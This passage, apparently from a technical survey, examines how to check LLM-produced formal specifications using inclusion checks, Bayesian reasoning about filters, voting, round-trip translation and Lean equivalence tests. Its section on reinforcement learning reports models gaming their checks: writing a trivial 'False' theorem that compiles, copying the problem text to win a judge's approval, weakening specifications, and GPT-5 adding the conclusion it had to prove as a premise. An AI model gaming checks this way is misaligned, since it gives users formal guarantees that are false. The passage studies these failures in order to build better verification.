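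A formula never fails inclusion for being too strong, just as it never fails consistency for being too weak. B passes the inclusion check, and so does G ¬h, under which the heater never comes on. A contradiction passes for every rule because it allows no behaviour, so inclusion must be paired with a satisfiability test.

The engineer could also get the same guarantee by adding the rule to the formula, since φ ∧ ψ always respects ψ. But checking first can reveal a problem, because if the author's intent respects the rule, any formula that breaks it must be too weak.

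The guarantee depends on how well we can justify trusting ψ. Hall and Eiers used the same kind of query to check a model's answers to 65 questions about what the hemodialysis machine must do in a given state. When the model received counterexamples to its wrong answers, 98.5% of its final answers followed from the 64 formulas, compared with 55.4% without feedback. But a language model had translated those formulas too, so an answer can follow from them and still be wrong about the machine.

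### A violation rate of zero

*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a system built around the inclusion check. It uses GPT-4 to translate driving instructions into LTL, then compares each formula with a rule that a person has already written in LTL. If the formula allows a behaviour that the rule forbids, one copy of the model explains this counterexample and another revises the formula. The system outputs a formula only after it passes the check.

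On 50 generated driving instructions, 98% of the first translations violated the rule. None of the final outputs did, because the system is designed to withhold every formula that fails. It produced an output for 36 of the instructions. For the other 14, it reached the limit of 25 revisions, the verification software failed, or no formula for the task could satisfy the rule.

All 50 tests used the same strange rule. As printed, it has the form G P → G Q, where Q means that the car has gone straight for a kilometre and has arrived. A car can comply by keeping Q true at every step, including the first, or by making P false at some step. With the arrows grouped in the usual way, making P false means turning right and going straight for 500 metres at the same step without turning left. Neither way of complying has much to do with safety. An inclusion check proves that a formula respects the rule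 it is given, but somebody still has to establish that the rule is a good one.

The worked example raises a further difficulty. Its instruction begins "go straight for 200 meters", and the first translation includes F(straight_200m). After the revisions, this part has become

F(straight_200m) ∨ G(¬straight_200m),

which is a tautology: either the car goes straight for 200 metres at some point or it never does. Li and colleagues describe the change as an additional restriction, but it removes the first leg of the journey from the requirement.

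The final formula allows behaviour that breaks the printed rule. It requires an atom about the destination's position to be true at the second step, and it allows every other atom to stay false for ever. The rule then fails because P is always true and Q never is. Either one of the printed formulas contains a mistake or the software checked something else. The proof applies only to the files that the checker received.

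Those files must also use the same atoms for the same things. The rule uses right_turn, while the final formula uses right_turn_Maple_St. A language model matches the names, and the checker treats unmatched names as unrelated atoms, so a rule restricting a turn has no effect on a formula that uses an unmatched name for the same turn.

Li and colleagues found that 88% of the outputs were consistent in meaning with the instructions. They attribute some of the remaining differences to steps the system added or rearranged to satisfy the rule. If a driver asks for something the rule forbids, no formula can satisfy both the rule and the request. A system that always returns a compliant formula should therefore show the driver what it changed.

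## How much passing a check is worth

A satisfiability test, an inclusion check and a language model that grades translations all filter the translator's output. If a formula passes, the chance that it matches the intent depends on how often the translator was right before filtering and on how many of its wrong formulas the filter rejects.

### From a pass rate to a probability

Let T mean that a formula is faithful and A that the filter accepts it. By Bayes' theorem,

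P(T given A) = P(A given T) × P(T) / P(A).

If every faithful formula passes, P(A given T) is 1, which leaves

P(T given A) = P(T) / P(A).

Spot's two tests meet this condition, except where the requirement is contradictory or empty. A filter that accepts almost everything has P(A) close to 1, so a pass hardly changes the probability.

We can try this on the numbers in NeuroNL2LTL, using equivalence to the benchmark's reference formula as a proxy for T. Quansah and Bonnah report that, overall, 27.8% of outputs matched the reference and 86.2% passed the check, so an accepted output matched with probability 27.8 / 86.2, or 32%.

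Their breakdown of errors is inconsistent with those rates. In it, 71.6% of the wrong outputs passed, which is 51.7% of all outputs. Adding the 27.8% that were correct gives a pass rate of 79.5%, so the probability that an accepted formula matches the reference is 27.8 / 79.5, or 35%. By either figure, about two in three accepted formulas don't match the reference.

The *likelihood ratio* of a pass measures how much the check itself contributes:

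P(A given T) / P(A given not T).

Multiplying the odds that a formula is faithful by this ratio gives the odds after it passes the check. The ratio is about 1.4 (1 / 0.716) based on the error breakdown and about 1.2 based on the overall rates. A ratio of 1.4 raises NeuroNL2LTL's odds from 0.39 to 0.54, which is the 35% probability above. A rejection is far more informative than a pass, since faithful formulas don't fail the check.

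Running Spot a second time adds nothing because it returns the same result. Ratios multiply only when the checks' errors are independent, and raising NeuroNL2LTL from 27.8% to 99% would take 17 independent checks, each with a ratio of 1.4.

Now suppose a translator is already right 99% of the time. Its odds of being right are 99 to 1, and a pass with a ratio of 1.4 raises them to about 138 to 1, or 99.3%. Wrong formulas fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 139 among those that pass. The real improvement is probably smaller, because this calculation assumes that contradictions and tautologies make up as large a share of a good translator's mistakes as they do of NeuroNL2LTL's. Neither appeared when Newcomb and Ochoa classified the errors of stronger models.

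Other filters also weaken as the models improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use to train language models. One grader that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. Even if it accepted every right answer, its likelihood ratio would have fallen from 3.1 to 1.2.

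### Sixty-four requirements at once

An engineer usually needs a whole document translated. The hemodialysis requirements that Hall and Eiers audited numbered 64. If each translation is 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 are right is

0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53.

Passing Spot's tests, at a ratio of 1.4, would raise this to about 63%. For a 95% chance that the whole set is right, each formula would need a 99.92% chance of being right.

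Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A translator that mistranslates one glossary entry may get every requirement that uses it wrong. Clustering makes it more likely that the whole set is right, but when there are errors, they tend to affect several formulas. The expected number of wrong formulas is 0.64 whether or not errors cluster.

### Accepting fewer translations

A stricter filter can make a pass stronger evidence that a formula is correct, but it also rejects some correct formulas. VeriTrans, the system that translates requirements into propositional logic and back, scores each translation by comparing the words of the two English texts. The user sets a minimum score, and the system rejects any translation below it. Liu and Srivastva tested VeriTrans on 2,100 specifications with known formulas.

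| Similarity score | Specifications | Equivalent to the benchmark's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3% |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6% |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2% |
| Below 70 | 552 | 54.1% |

About 84% of all the translations were equivalent. If a user keeps only those scoring 80 or more, 61% remain, and about 97% of these are equivalent. This filter passes 70% of the right translations and 10% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. But it also discards about 530 right translations along with about 290 wrong ones, and someone has to handle them all another way.

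Another result from Liu and Srivastva casts doubt on the table. They checked whether a solver's verdict on each translation, satisfiable or not, matched the benchmark's label. The match rate stayed near 94% wherever they set the threshold between 60 and 95. Equivalent formulas always get the same verdict, so if 98.3% of the translations scoring 90 or more were equivalent to the benchmark's formulas, at least 98.3% of their verdicts should have matched the labels, unless the benchmark's labels disagree with its own formulas. The table therefore illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it reliably.

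The verdicts also suggest that wrong translations tend to be too weak. They were correct for 99.8% of the satisfiable specifications but only 89.1% of the unsatisfiable ones. Weak formulas would produce this pattern, because dropping a condition can make an unsatisfiable specification satisfiable but never the reverse.

### Repairing what the filter rejects

NeuroNL2LTL instead tries to repair rejected outputs so that they pass. Its repair module handled 10.5% of outputs and got 87.3% of those to pass. The repaired outputs matched the reference 18.4% of the time, compared with 29.1% for outputs that needed no repair. Both groups had passed the same tests, so it is worth recording whether a formula passed at the first attempt. Quansah and Bonnah suggest that the outputs needing repair came from harder requirements. Also, neither repair method uses the English text, so the repairs are designed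 only to make formulas pass.

At these rates, the module repairs about 92 of every 1,000 outputs. Of those, 17 match the reference and 75 do not. Without the module, the user would have received no formula in those cases. Repair is therefore worth doing only if a right formula does the user more than four times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

Quansah and Bonnah say the module raised equivalence by 3.7 percentage points, from 24.1% without it, but seventeen formulas in 1,000 come to only 1.7 points. The repair rates would also leave about 99% of outputs passing, which matches neither pass rate above.

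Repair has worked better in Lean, where many failures are technical. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B translate 300 competition problems, each supplied with an informal proof, with up to five rounds of correction. The model got no feedback in one set of runs, Lean's error messages in another, and both error messages and criticism from a language-model judge in a third. A different model acted as an outside judge and approved a statement only if four separate verdicts all agreed.

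| Feedback | Compiles | Compiles, outside judge approves | Compiles, judge in the loop approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| Lean's messages | 96.0% | 74.3% | 73.3% |
| Lean's messages and the judge's criticism | 97.3% | 76.3% | 96.3% |

Lean's messages raised the compilation rate by 23 points and the outside judge's approval rate by 20, so most of the additional statements that compiled seem to have been good. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent did much worse with the same kind of feedback.

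The last row shows that one judge's approval became much weaker evidence once its criticism was used to make corrections, even though nobody had trained the translator to win that approval. When neither judge took part in the corrections, the two approved almost the same share of statements. When one judge's criticism was used, its own approval rate rose by 23 points and the outside judge's by 2. The outside judge also makes mistakes, so the resulting 20-point difference between them is not a count of errors.

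Passing a check can be weak evidence that a translation is right, partly because the translator may make many attempts. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a small judge on deliberately altered translations of undergraduate mathematics, and the judge rejected 79.7% of them. If a translator offers eight wrong candidates and the judge's errors are independent, the judge has a 16% chance (0.797⁸) of rejecting all eight, so a system that keeps trying until something passes will usually get a wrong statement accepted.

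### Training the translator on the check

Reinforcement learning puts the same pressure on a filter over many thousands of attempts. In the last stage of NeuroNL2LTL's training, the encoder writes several candidates for each requirement, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the encoder to make the higher-scoring candidates more likely. The score is

R = α × (1 if the output parses) + β × (1 if the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial) − γ × (repair cost),

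where α, β and γ are fixed weights.

The requirement does not appear in this reward. The output "always, p" parses without repair, is satisfiable because p can stay true, and is non-trivial because p can be false, so it earns the full α + β whatever the requirement was. An encoder that answered "always, p" to everything would get a perfect score. Since every output, right or wrong, would pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be exactly 1.

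NeuroNL2LTL moved in that direction but did not get all the way there. The last three rows below follow from Quansah and Bonnah's results for the system with and without this training stage.

| | Without the stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that match the reference | 18.2% | 27.8% |
| Outputs that pass every check | 73% | 86% |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 67% | 81% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.5 | 1.2 |
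| Accepted outputs that match the reference | 25% | 32% |

After the training, passing the check was weaker evidence that a formula was right, but a formula that passed was more likely to be right because the translator had improved. That improvement needs explaining, since the reward doesn't depend on the requirement.

Some of the gain in equivalence comes from eliminating outputs that were certain to be wrong. If training had only replaced failing outputs with passing ones, and the share of passing outputs that were right had stayed the same, equivalence would have risen from 18.2% to about 21.4% at the final pass rate. That is a third of the reported gain. Even if every output had passed, equivalence could not have exceeded 25%.

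The rest may come from skills that serve both purposes. An encoder that gets better at closing its clauses may also get better at putting "always" in front of the right one. Or the content of the reward may matter less than it seems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training language models on rewards assigned by coin toss. Some of them still improved, apparently because they could already produce the useful behaviour and some of the random updates happened to reinforce it. Quansah and Bonnah compared their system with one that skipped the stage, so their result does not separate the effect of Spot's verdicts from that of further training. A run with random rewards would help separate the two.

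*SpecRL*, which covers writing specifications for existing programs, reports a similar result. Its main measure is the share of results the program could never produce that a specification rejects. A small model scored 17.8% before this training. Rewarding it only for compiling and passing the Dafny verifier raised the score to 19.1%, and adding a reward for rejecting impossible results raised it to 22.2%. The verifier does penalize weak specifications indirectly, because when one program calls another, it checks the caller using the called program's specification, and the proof can fail if that specification is too weak.

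Gupta and Joshi's survey helps to explain when an imperfect check is good enough to train on. If a grader's errors are random, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = P(A given T) − P(A given not T).

For NeuroNL2LTL before this stage, J was about 1 − 0.67, or 0.33. When J is positive, random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can trigger at will are much more dangerous. In one cited experiment, a grader wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When a similar trick worked only half the time, the model did not adopt it, because it offered too little advantage over trying to answer correctly.

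The formula "Always, p" passes the check every time, but training can reinforce this trick only if the model first produces it by chance and it earns more reward than the model's usual outputs. About 73% of NeuroNL2LTL's ordinary outputs already passed before the stage began, so the trick may have offered too little extra reward.

### Translators that drifted

Gaming the check raises a model's reward much more when its ordinary attempts nearly always fail. Huang and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters to translate mathematics into Lean. A similar model without this training wrote Lean that compiled for fewer than 4% of textbook problems. When they rewarded their model only for compiling, it soon wrote the same irrelevant statement for every problem. For an exercise about functions of a complex variable, it wrote a theorem with a plausible name that stated only "False".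 All of its outputs on the test set compiled, but a language-model judge rated none of them consistent with the problem. They had also left out the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, which may have made the drift easier.

They then rewarded the model when the judge approved its output, whether or not the output compiled. The model began copying the English problem into its answer. The judge approved 75% of these outputs, but only 0.3% compiled.

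Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed a more gradual drift in models that write Dafny specifications for existing code. As the models were rewarded for compiling and for passing the verifier, more and more of their specifications passed, but the share at least as strong as the reference kept falling. The models were leaving out clauses that the verifier could not prove, so the specifications were true of the program but too weak.

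Weak specifications cause the same problem when a model writes the program instead. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a programming task whose specification required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned the same number earned the full reward.

Without such training, models do not necessarily game a checker. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 and asked them to translate the premises into Lean and prove or refute a conclusion. When a model did both in one pass, it usually reported failure rather than distort the premises to make a proof succeed, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming, though they note that their methods could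 miss some.

The result changed when they made the translation final first and asked for the proof separately. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added its own premises, and more than half the time the added premise was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. It tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the final translation, but some of its translations were wrong from the start.

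### Rewards that test meaning

To counter the drift, researchers add a reward that depends on what the formula should mean. Yan and colleagues rewarded the model when its specification accepted every input that a reference specification accepts and guaranteed at least as much about the result. This stopped the specifications from getting weaker but slightly lowered the share that passed the verifier.

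The reward stops improving a specification once it is as strong as the reference, which may itself be weak. *SpecRL* gives the example of a program that searches a list for a name. The reference required any match the program reported to be real, but put no condition on reports of no match, and it rejected only 2 of 8 wrong results. A model trained with a reward like Yan and colleagues' wrote a specification that rejected 5, and the model trained on the wrong results wrote one that rejected all 8.

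*SpecRL*'s reward would give 0.50 to a specification that is always true, because it compiles and verifies, but only 0.20 to a serious attempt that compiles but can't be proved. The researchers therefore gave obviously empty specifications a reward of zero. They also tried removing the reward for passing the verifier. The model then rejected the largest share of wrong results, 29.4%, but fewer of its specifications were provable than before reinforcement learning began, presumably because many had become too strong.

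When there are no references or tests, a language model can judge the meaning. *ReForm* (2025), a separate project despite its name, rewards a Lean translation only if it compiles and a judge finds it consistent with the problem. Huang and colleagues used the same two checks, which raised accuracy on one undergraduate benchmark from 4% to 26%, as measured by a second judge.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 compiling statements by hand to check whether the model had learned to fool judges. People accepted 38.8% and the second judge accepted 50.4%. For an existing translator without this training, people accepted 25.0% and the judge accepted 37.4%. The judge's rate was about 12 percentage points higher than people's in both cases. Huang and colleagues take the similar gap as a sign that the model had not learned to exploit the judge, but the gap also means that the judge's scores overstate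 how good both translators are.

Back-translation checks are easier to game. In *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026), a model earns a reward when its Lean, translated back into English, resembles the original text. In some cases the back-translator repeated the original, which earned a perfect score regardless of what the Lean meant.

The best results so far come from running specifications on examples. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models to write Lean specifications for programming problems. Many specifications can't be executed directly, so each comes with a runnable version, which a program tests on correct and incorrect results. Language-model judges then assess whether the specification captures the problem. Several rules guard against gaming. For instance, a test counts only if it uses the model's own specification,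 and an answer that hard-codes the test cases gets no credit.

Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the share of acceptable specifications at the first attempt from 10.1% to 58.6% for the smaller model and from 18.7% to 65.7% for the larger. Those scores use the same kinds of test and judge as the training did, so they could partly reflect gaming. But the models also improved on Verina, a separate benchmark that scores specifications against human-checked references. The smaller model rose from 37.3% to 87.0% and the larger from 57.3% to 91.9%. The reward carries information about intent because it uses examples whose correct results came from somebody's working solution.

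Two of the researchers then read 100 specifications that had passed every check and confirmed 90 as correct, which directly estimates P(T given A). All ten errors were in the part that defines which inputs are valid. For 99.2% of accepted outputs, the researchers could also prove in Lean that the specification and its runnable version agree. But an expert who reviewed the project's 300 benchmark problems found nine in which both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

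## Comparing separate translations of the same requirement

An engineer who has no trusted rule, test cases or reference formula can still ask for another translation of the same sentence and have a solver compare the two. Formulas φ and ψ are *equivalent* if they allow exactly the same behaviours. To check this, the solver tests whether two combinations are satisfiable:

- φ ∧ ¬ψ, which is true of any behaviour that φ allows and ψ forbids;
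- ¬φ ∧ ψ, which is true of any behaviour that ψ allows and φ forbids.

Two formulas are equivalent, however different they look, if no behaviour satisfies one but not the other. Otherwise the solver returns such a behaviour. For heater candidates A and B, A ∧ ¬B is satisfied when the door opens and never closes, while ¬A ∧ B is unsatisfiable, so B is strictly stronger than A. A and D each allow a behaviour that the other rules out, and the solver can return an example of each.

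The result also depends on the background facts given to the solver. If the engineer adds the assumption that a closing eventually follows every opening, A and B become equivalent, and nobody has to choose between them. The two formulas must also use the same atoms for the same things, so most systems give the translator a fixed vocabulary.

A difference proves that at least one formula is unfaithful. The value of an agreement depends on how the two translations came about.

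### Voting among samples

In *plurality voting*, a system asks a model for many translations, has a solver sort them into groups of equivalent formulas, and accepts the largest group. Suppose that each attempt produces the right meaning with probability p and the various wrong meanings with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. If two independent attempts agree, the chance that they agree on the right meaning is

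p² / (p² + q₁² + q₂² + …).

If a translator is right half the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong meanings, two translations that agree are right 91% of the time. If it always makes the same error instead, they are right only 50% of the time, the same as a single translation.

Real errors can be even more concentrated. On HumanEval/135, Dai and colleagues' task about the last decrease in a list, 8 of 30 attempts shared one wrong formula and only 5 were right. At those rates, two new attempts agree on that wrong formula with probability (8/30)², or 7.1%, and on the right one with probability (5/30)², or 2.8%. Requiring three matching attempts raises the odds that the agreed formula is the wrong one rather than the right one from about 2.6 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the attempts that share the wrong formula will almost certainly remain the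 largest group.

The 30 attempts were independent in the sense that the model made each one without access to the others. Their errors are still correlated because the same model translated the same words each time, with the same tendencies. Dai and colleagues add that different models also tend to share errors, so a vote among several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Agreement among samples therefore shows that the text leads the translator to one reading, but the author may have intended another, as the engineer who meant B did.

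*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial Amazon service that uses redundant translation. Language models first translate a written policy into logic, with optional human guidance. To check a statement against the policy, the service translates the statement several times and tests whether the translations are equivalent. Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99% on their benchmarks and almost no false positives in identifying logically valid statements. "Soundness" here describes the whole service, including its translations. Redundant translation protects against errors in translating the statement, but a mistake in the policy's formula affects every check. Human guidance is therefore most valuable when the policy is first formalized.

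### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

If several translations of one sentence differ in meaning, the sentence itself may be unclear. Hall and Eiers used this idea in VERIMED, their audit of hemodialysis requirements. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of the 64 requirements into a formula five times, at a setting that makes its output more varied, and compared every pair of translations for each requirement. For 12 requirements, the formulas were not all equivalent.

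One requirement limits the temperature of the dialysis fluid to a range from 33 to 40°C. Some formulas excluded both limits, some included both, and some excluded 33 but included 40. The solver returned exactly 33°C and exactly 40°C as the cases where the formulas disagreed. Two other requirements set thresholds for detecting air at flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so the text is unclear about which threshold applies at exactly 200 mL/min.

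VERIMED then gives the disputed cases to the model, which rewrites the requirement until all five translations agree. After this step, none of the 64 requirements produced conflicting formulas. But the model's rewrite may differ from what the requirement's author intended, for example on whether the range includes 33°C, so VERIMED passes it to the user for review.

Translations can also disagree because one contains a simple mistake. Checking whether both answers to the disputed case are reasonable helps a person tell such a mistake from an ambiguous requirement.

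Agreement also doesn't show that a sentence is clear. Suppose a model translates the heater sentence as A 90% of the time and as B otherwise. All five attempts then produce A with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so more than half the time the test misses an ambiguity that could matter to the engineer.

The task about rotated words shows how sampling can hide a choice. When Dai and colleagues' model wrote ordinary SMT-LIB, 13 of its 22 valid formulas handled the empty word one way and only 2 handled it the other way. A majority vote would have picked the first way without anyone noticing that there was a choice. The conflict became obvious only when the model wrote in two unusual languages and nearly always chose one answer in the first language and the other answer in the second.

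### Round trips

A *round trip* translates a requirement into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into a second formula. A solver then compares the two formulas. VeriTrans compares the two English texts instead.

A weakness of the round trip is that the two steps after the first translation don't use the original requirement. The comparison therefore tests whether the model can describe the first formula and recover it from the description, and the model may do this just as well when the formula is wrong.

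Suppose the heater sentence is meant as A, but the translator produces D. The back-translation might read "At the moment the door opens, the heater is off", which translates into D again, so the wrong formula passes. If the translator had produced A, the back-translation might have said that the heater stays off "until the door is closed". Translating that into a formula could give B, and the faithful formula would fail.

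A pass is thus evidence that a formula is faithful only if faithful formulas pass more often than unfaithful ones. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured both pass rates with small models like Qwen2.5-7B, using correct first-order formulas and copies with one deliberate error, such as a missing negation or a reversed implication.

| Benchmark | Correct formulas that pass | Altered formulas that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
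|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 90.3% | 78.0% | 1.2 |
| PrOntoQA | 94.2% | 84.0% | 1.1 |
| LongFaithCheck | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.75 |

On the first two benchmarks, a pass gives almost no information about whether a translation is correct. On LongFaithCheck, which has longer sentences, the small models could hardly ever recover a formula from its description, whether or not the formula was correct. Stronger models would recover more formulas, including incorrect ones.

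### Round trips on Texas law

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried the method with stronger models on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas statutes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated the rules using a fixed vocabulary for each subject, and Z3 compared the formulas.

When a round trip fails, a language model looks for the step that changed the meaning. It compares the rule with the first formula, the first formula with the back-translation, and the back-translation with the second formula, stopping at the first mismatch. The system repairs that step, reruns any later ones and tries again, up to three times.

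| Rules | Translator | Model that locates the fault | Equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (150) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 128 |
| Traffic (150) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 124 |
| Traffic (150) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 | 136 |
| Wildlife (77) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 66 |
| Wildlife (77) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 60 |
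| Wildlife (77) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 | 72 |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating its own errors. It attributed the error to the first translation 83% of the time on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. When the prompt no longer told it to examine the steps in order, those shares fell to 9% and 16%. A system that repeated the whole sequence of translations succeeded on 127 traffic rules and 65 wildlife rules, and the system that used GPT-5.2 to locate errors did slightly worse.

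Claude attributed most of the faults in its own round trips to the last step, where the model turns the back-translation into a formula. If Claude was right, many failed round trips began with a faithful formula, and rejecting them all would have discarded good translations.

This also affects what a pass means after repair. Repairing either of the last two steps leaves the first formula unchanged and alters only what the solver compares it with. If the first formula is right, the repair removes a false alarm. If it is wrong and the judge overlooks the error, the repair helps it pass. In both cases, the evidence that the first formula matches the rule comes from the judge.

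Amrollahi and colleagues therefore used a small language model as a separate check, to compare each original rule with its back-translation and flag pairs that contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. In the four runs where the same model translated and located faults, the small model flagged 57 of the 378 rules that passed (15%) and 23 of the 75 that failed (31%). Rules that passed were thus less likely to show an apparent change of meaning. This difference may overstate how well a pass indicates that the first formula is faithful, because a bad back-translation can cause both a failed round trip and a flag even when that formula is faithful. The small model also makes mistakes on legal English.

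No repair method could fix 26 of the rules. Some needed a term that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or numerical limits that depended on something else. Exceptions also caused trouble because the back-translation would restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next translation would then reverse its meaning.

Amrollahi and colleagues state explicitly that a round trip cannot prove a translation right, and VERIMED's results show that even a perfect score can be weak evidence. All 64 hemodialysis requirements passed its round trip, including the conductivity and temperature pairs that the model had encoded differently despite their matching wording. In a second document, with 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 passed at first and the other 9 passed after one repair.

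Comparing English texts can be misleading too. Herald is one of the Lean translators that Zhang and colleagues tested. According to *FormalRx*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), its developers scored it by comparing English back-translations of its output with the original problems. The published accuracy was 97%, but a Lean expert put the true figure at 67%, according to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025).

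### Writing the specification in two languages

Dai and colleagues try to make a model's errors less alike by changing the language it writes in. They call their method *contrapuntal languages*, after the musical practice of combining independent melodies. It builds a new pair of formal languages for every task:

1. The model writes ten ordinary SMT-LIB specifications, called seeds, some of which may be wrong.
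2. A program treats each seed as a tree and cuts it into fragments. Each fragment becomes a word in a new language, with gaps where other words attach.
3. The program cuts every seed a second time, in different places, to make another language. Both languages must be able to express every seed, but the trees for the same seed must never have the same shape in both.
4. The model writes ten specifications in each language. The system accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to a specification in the other language.

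In the heater example, one language might contain the words "G(o → …)" and "¬h W c", so A takes two words. The other might split the first into "G(…)" and "o → …", so A takes three. The model cannot copy the structure of its answer from one language to the other, so it should be less likely to repeat a mistake. Because the words come from the seeds, a correct answer can still use a good fragment of a wrong seed. On HumanEval/135, the method accepted correct specifications, while voting chose the common error.

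The table below gives the share of accepted specifications that allowed every correct output in the tests and rejected the output of every faulty program, whether the fault was deliberate or accidental.

| Tasks | Model | No check | Round trip | Voting | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash | 35% | 54% | 59% | 68% |
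| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, with reasoning | 42% | 71% | 63% | 69% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 9% | 11% | 26% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash | 20% | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, with reasoning | 28% | 41% | 58% | 64% |

Dai and colleagues summarize these results as average relative gains of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on the harder LiveCodeBench over the best competing method. About a third to a half of the accepted specifications were still wrong.

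The method also accepts far fewer answers. It returned a specification for 29.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting returned one for 73.3% and 48.8%. Part of the advantage may come from declining hard tasks. That is reasonable for a filter, but a vote that required a large majority would also decline some hard tasks, and the comparison did not include one.

The ablation is a better test of the languages themselves. Dai and colleagues split the seeds at random into two halves and built one language from each, no longer ensuring that both languages could express every seed or that the trees had different shapes. The share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15% in relative terms, so merely using two different languages isn't enough.

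In the same study, when two specifications written in ordinary SMT-LIB were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. When the two wrong specifications came from different contrapuntal languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%. Using different languages therefore prevented only about one in eight of these matches on HumanEval+. Most of the wrong specifications the method accepted were for tasks where no seed was right.

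The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting. Its results come from relatively small models. A stronger translator would produce more correct seeds, and its remaining errors might be more alike, since they would tend to occur where the text itself suggests the wrong reading.

### Using a grammar as the second translator

Clark and Katz compare a model's formula with readings from a rule-based translator. The English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, lists the possible structures of a sentence, and a program with fixed rules turns these structures into first-order formulas. "Every student read a book" gives two formulas, one in which the students may have read different books and one in which they all read the same book. The system accepts the model's formula if it is equivalent to either. If the system finds no match, it rejects the formula only when it has completed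 its search of the readings it can handle, and otherwise it gives no verdict.

On LongFaithCheck, the system accepted all 1,000 correct formulas and rejected all 1,000 altered ones. Its perfect score on altered formulas from two other benchmarks is less impressive, because Clark and Katz created them by altering correct formulas that the system had already accepted.

The system accepted a few translations produced by language models that did not match the reference. For sentences of the form "Some S is not P", the grammar also allowed the reading "It is not the case that some S is P", meaning that no S is P. Speakers rarely intend this. A match with the grammar shows that the words *can* carry a meaning, not that the author meant it. A similar check for temporal logic would have to accept both A and B.

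The system also gave no verdict on 22% of the correct formulas in ProofWriter. When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer a question only if the system had certified every formula involved, the program answered 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, all correctly. The system would probably fail to reach a verdict more often on an engineer's prose, because the sentences in these benchmarks follow controlled patterns and the fixed rules needed adjusting for each benchmark's conventions.

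### Comparing theorems in Lean

In mathematics, unrestricted equivalence can't show whether two theorems have the same meaning. If P and Q are both theorems, Lean can prove "P if and only if Q" by proving each one. Fermat's Last Theorem is provably equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2 in this sense.

Lean's definitional equality, which counts two expressions as the same if unfolding their definitions makes them identical, is too strict. It treats n + 0 and n as the same, but not 0 + n and n. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose a test between these extremes, called BEq. The test assumes one statement and tries to derive the other, with a language model picking each proof step from a short list of simple ones. The derivation must use the assumed statement and must work in both directions. For example, in one version of a theorem a group might have an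 even number of elements, while in another this number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. Each version follows from the other by a short argument.

Experts labelled 200 pairs, each made up of a model's translation and a reference statement, and judged 70 equivalent. BEq matched 51 of these and none of the other 130, while definitional equality matched only 8. A match under BEq is therefore good evidence that two statements have the same content, but a failure may only mean that the model did not find the argument for their equivalence. Permitting more powerful steps would identify more true matches but also bring back the problem of matching unrelated theorems.

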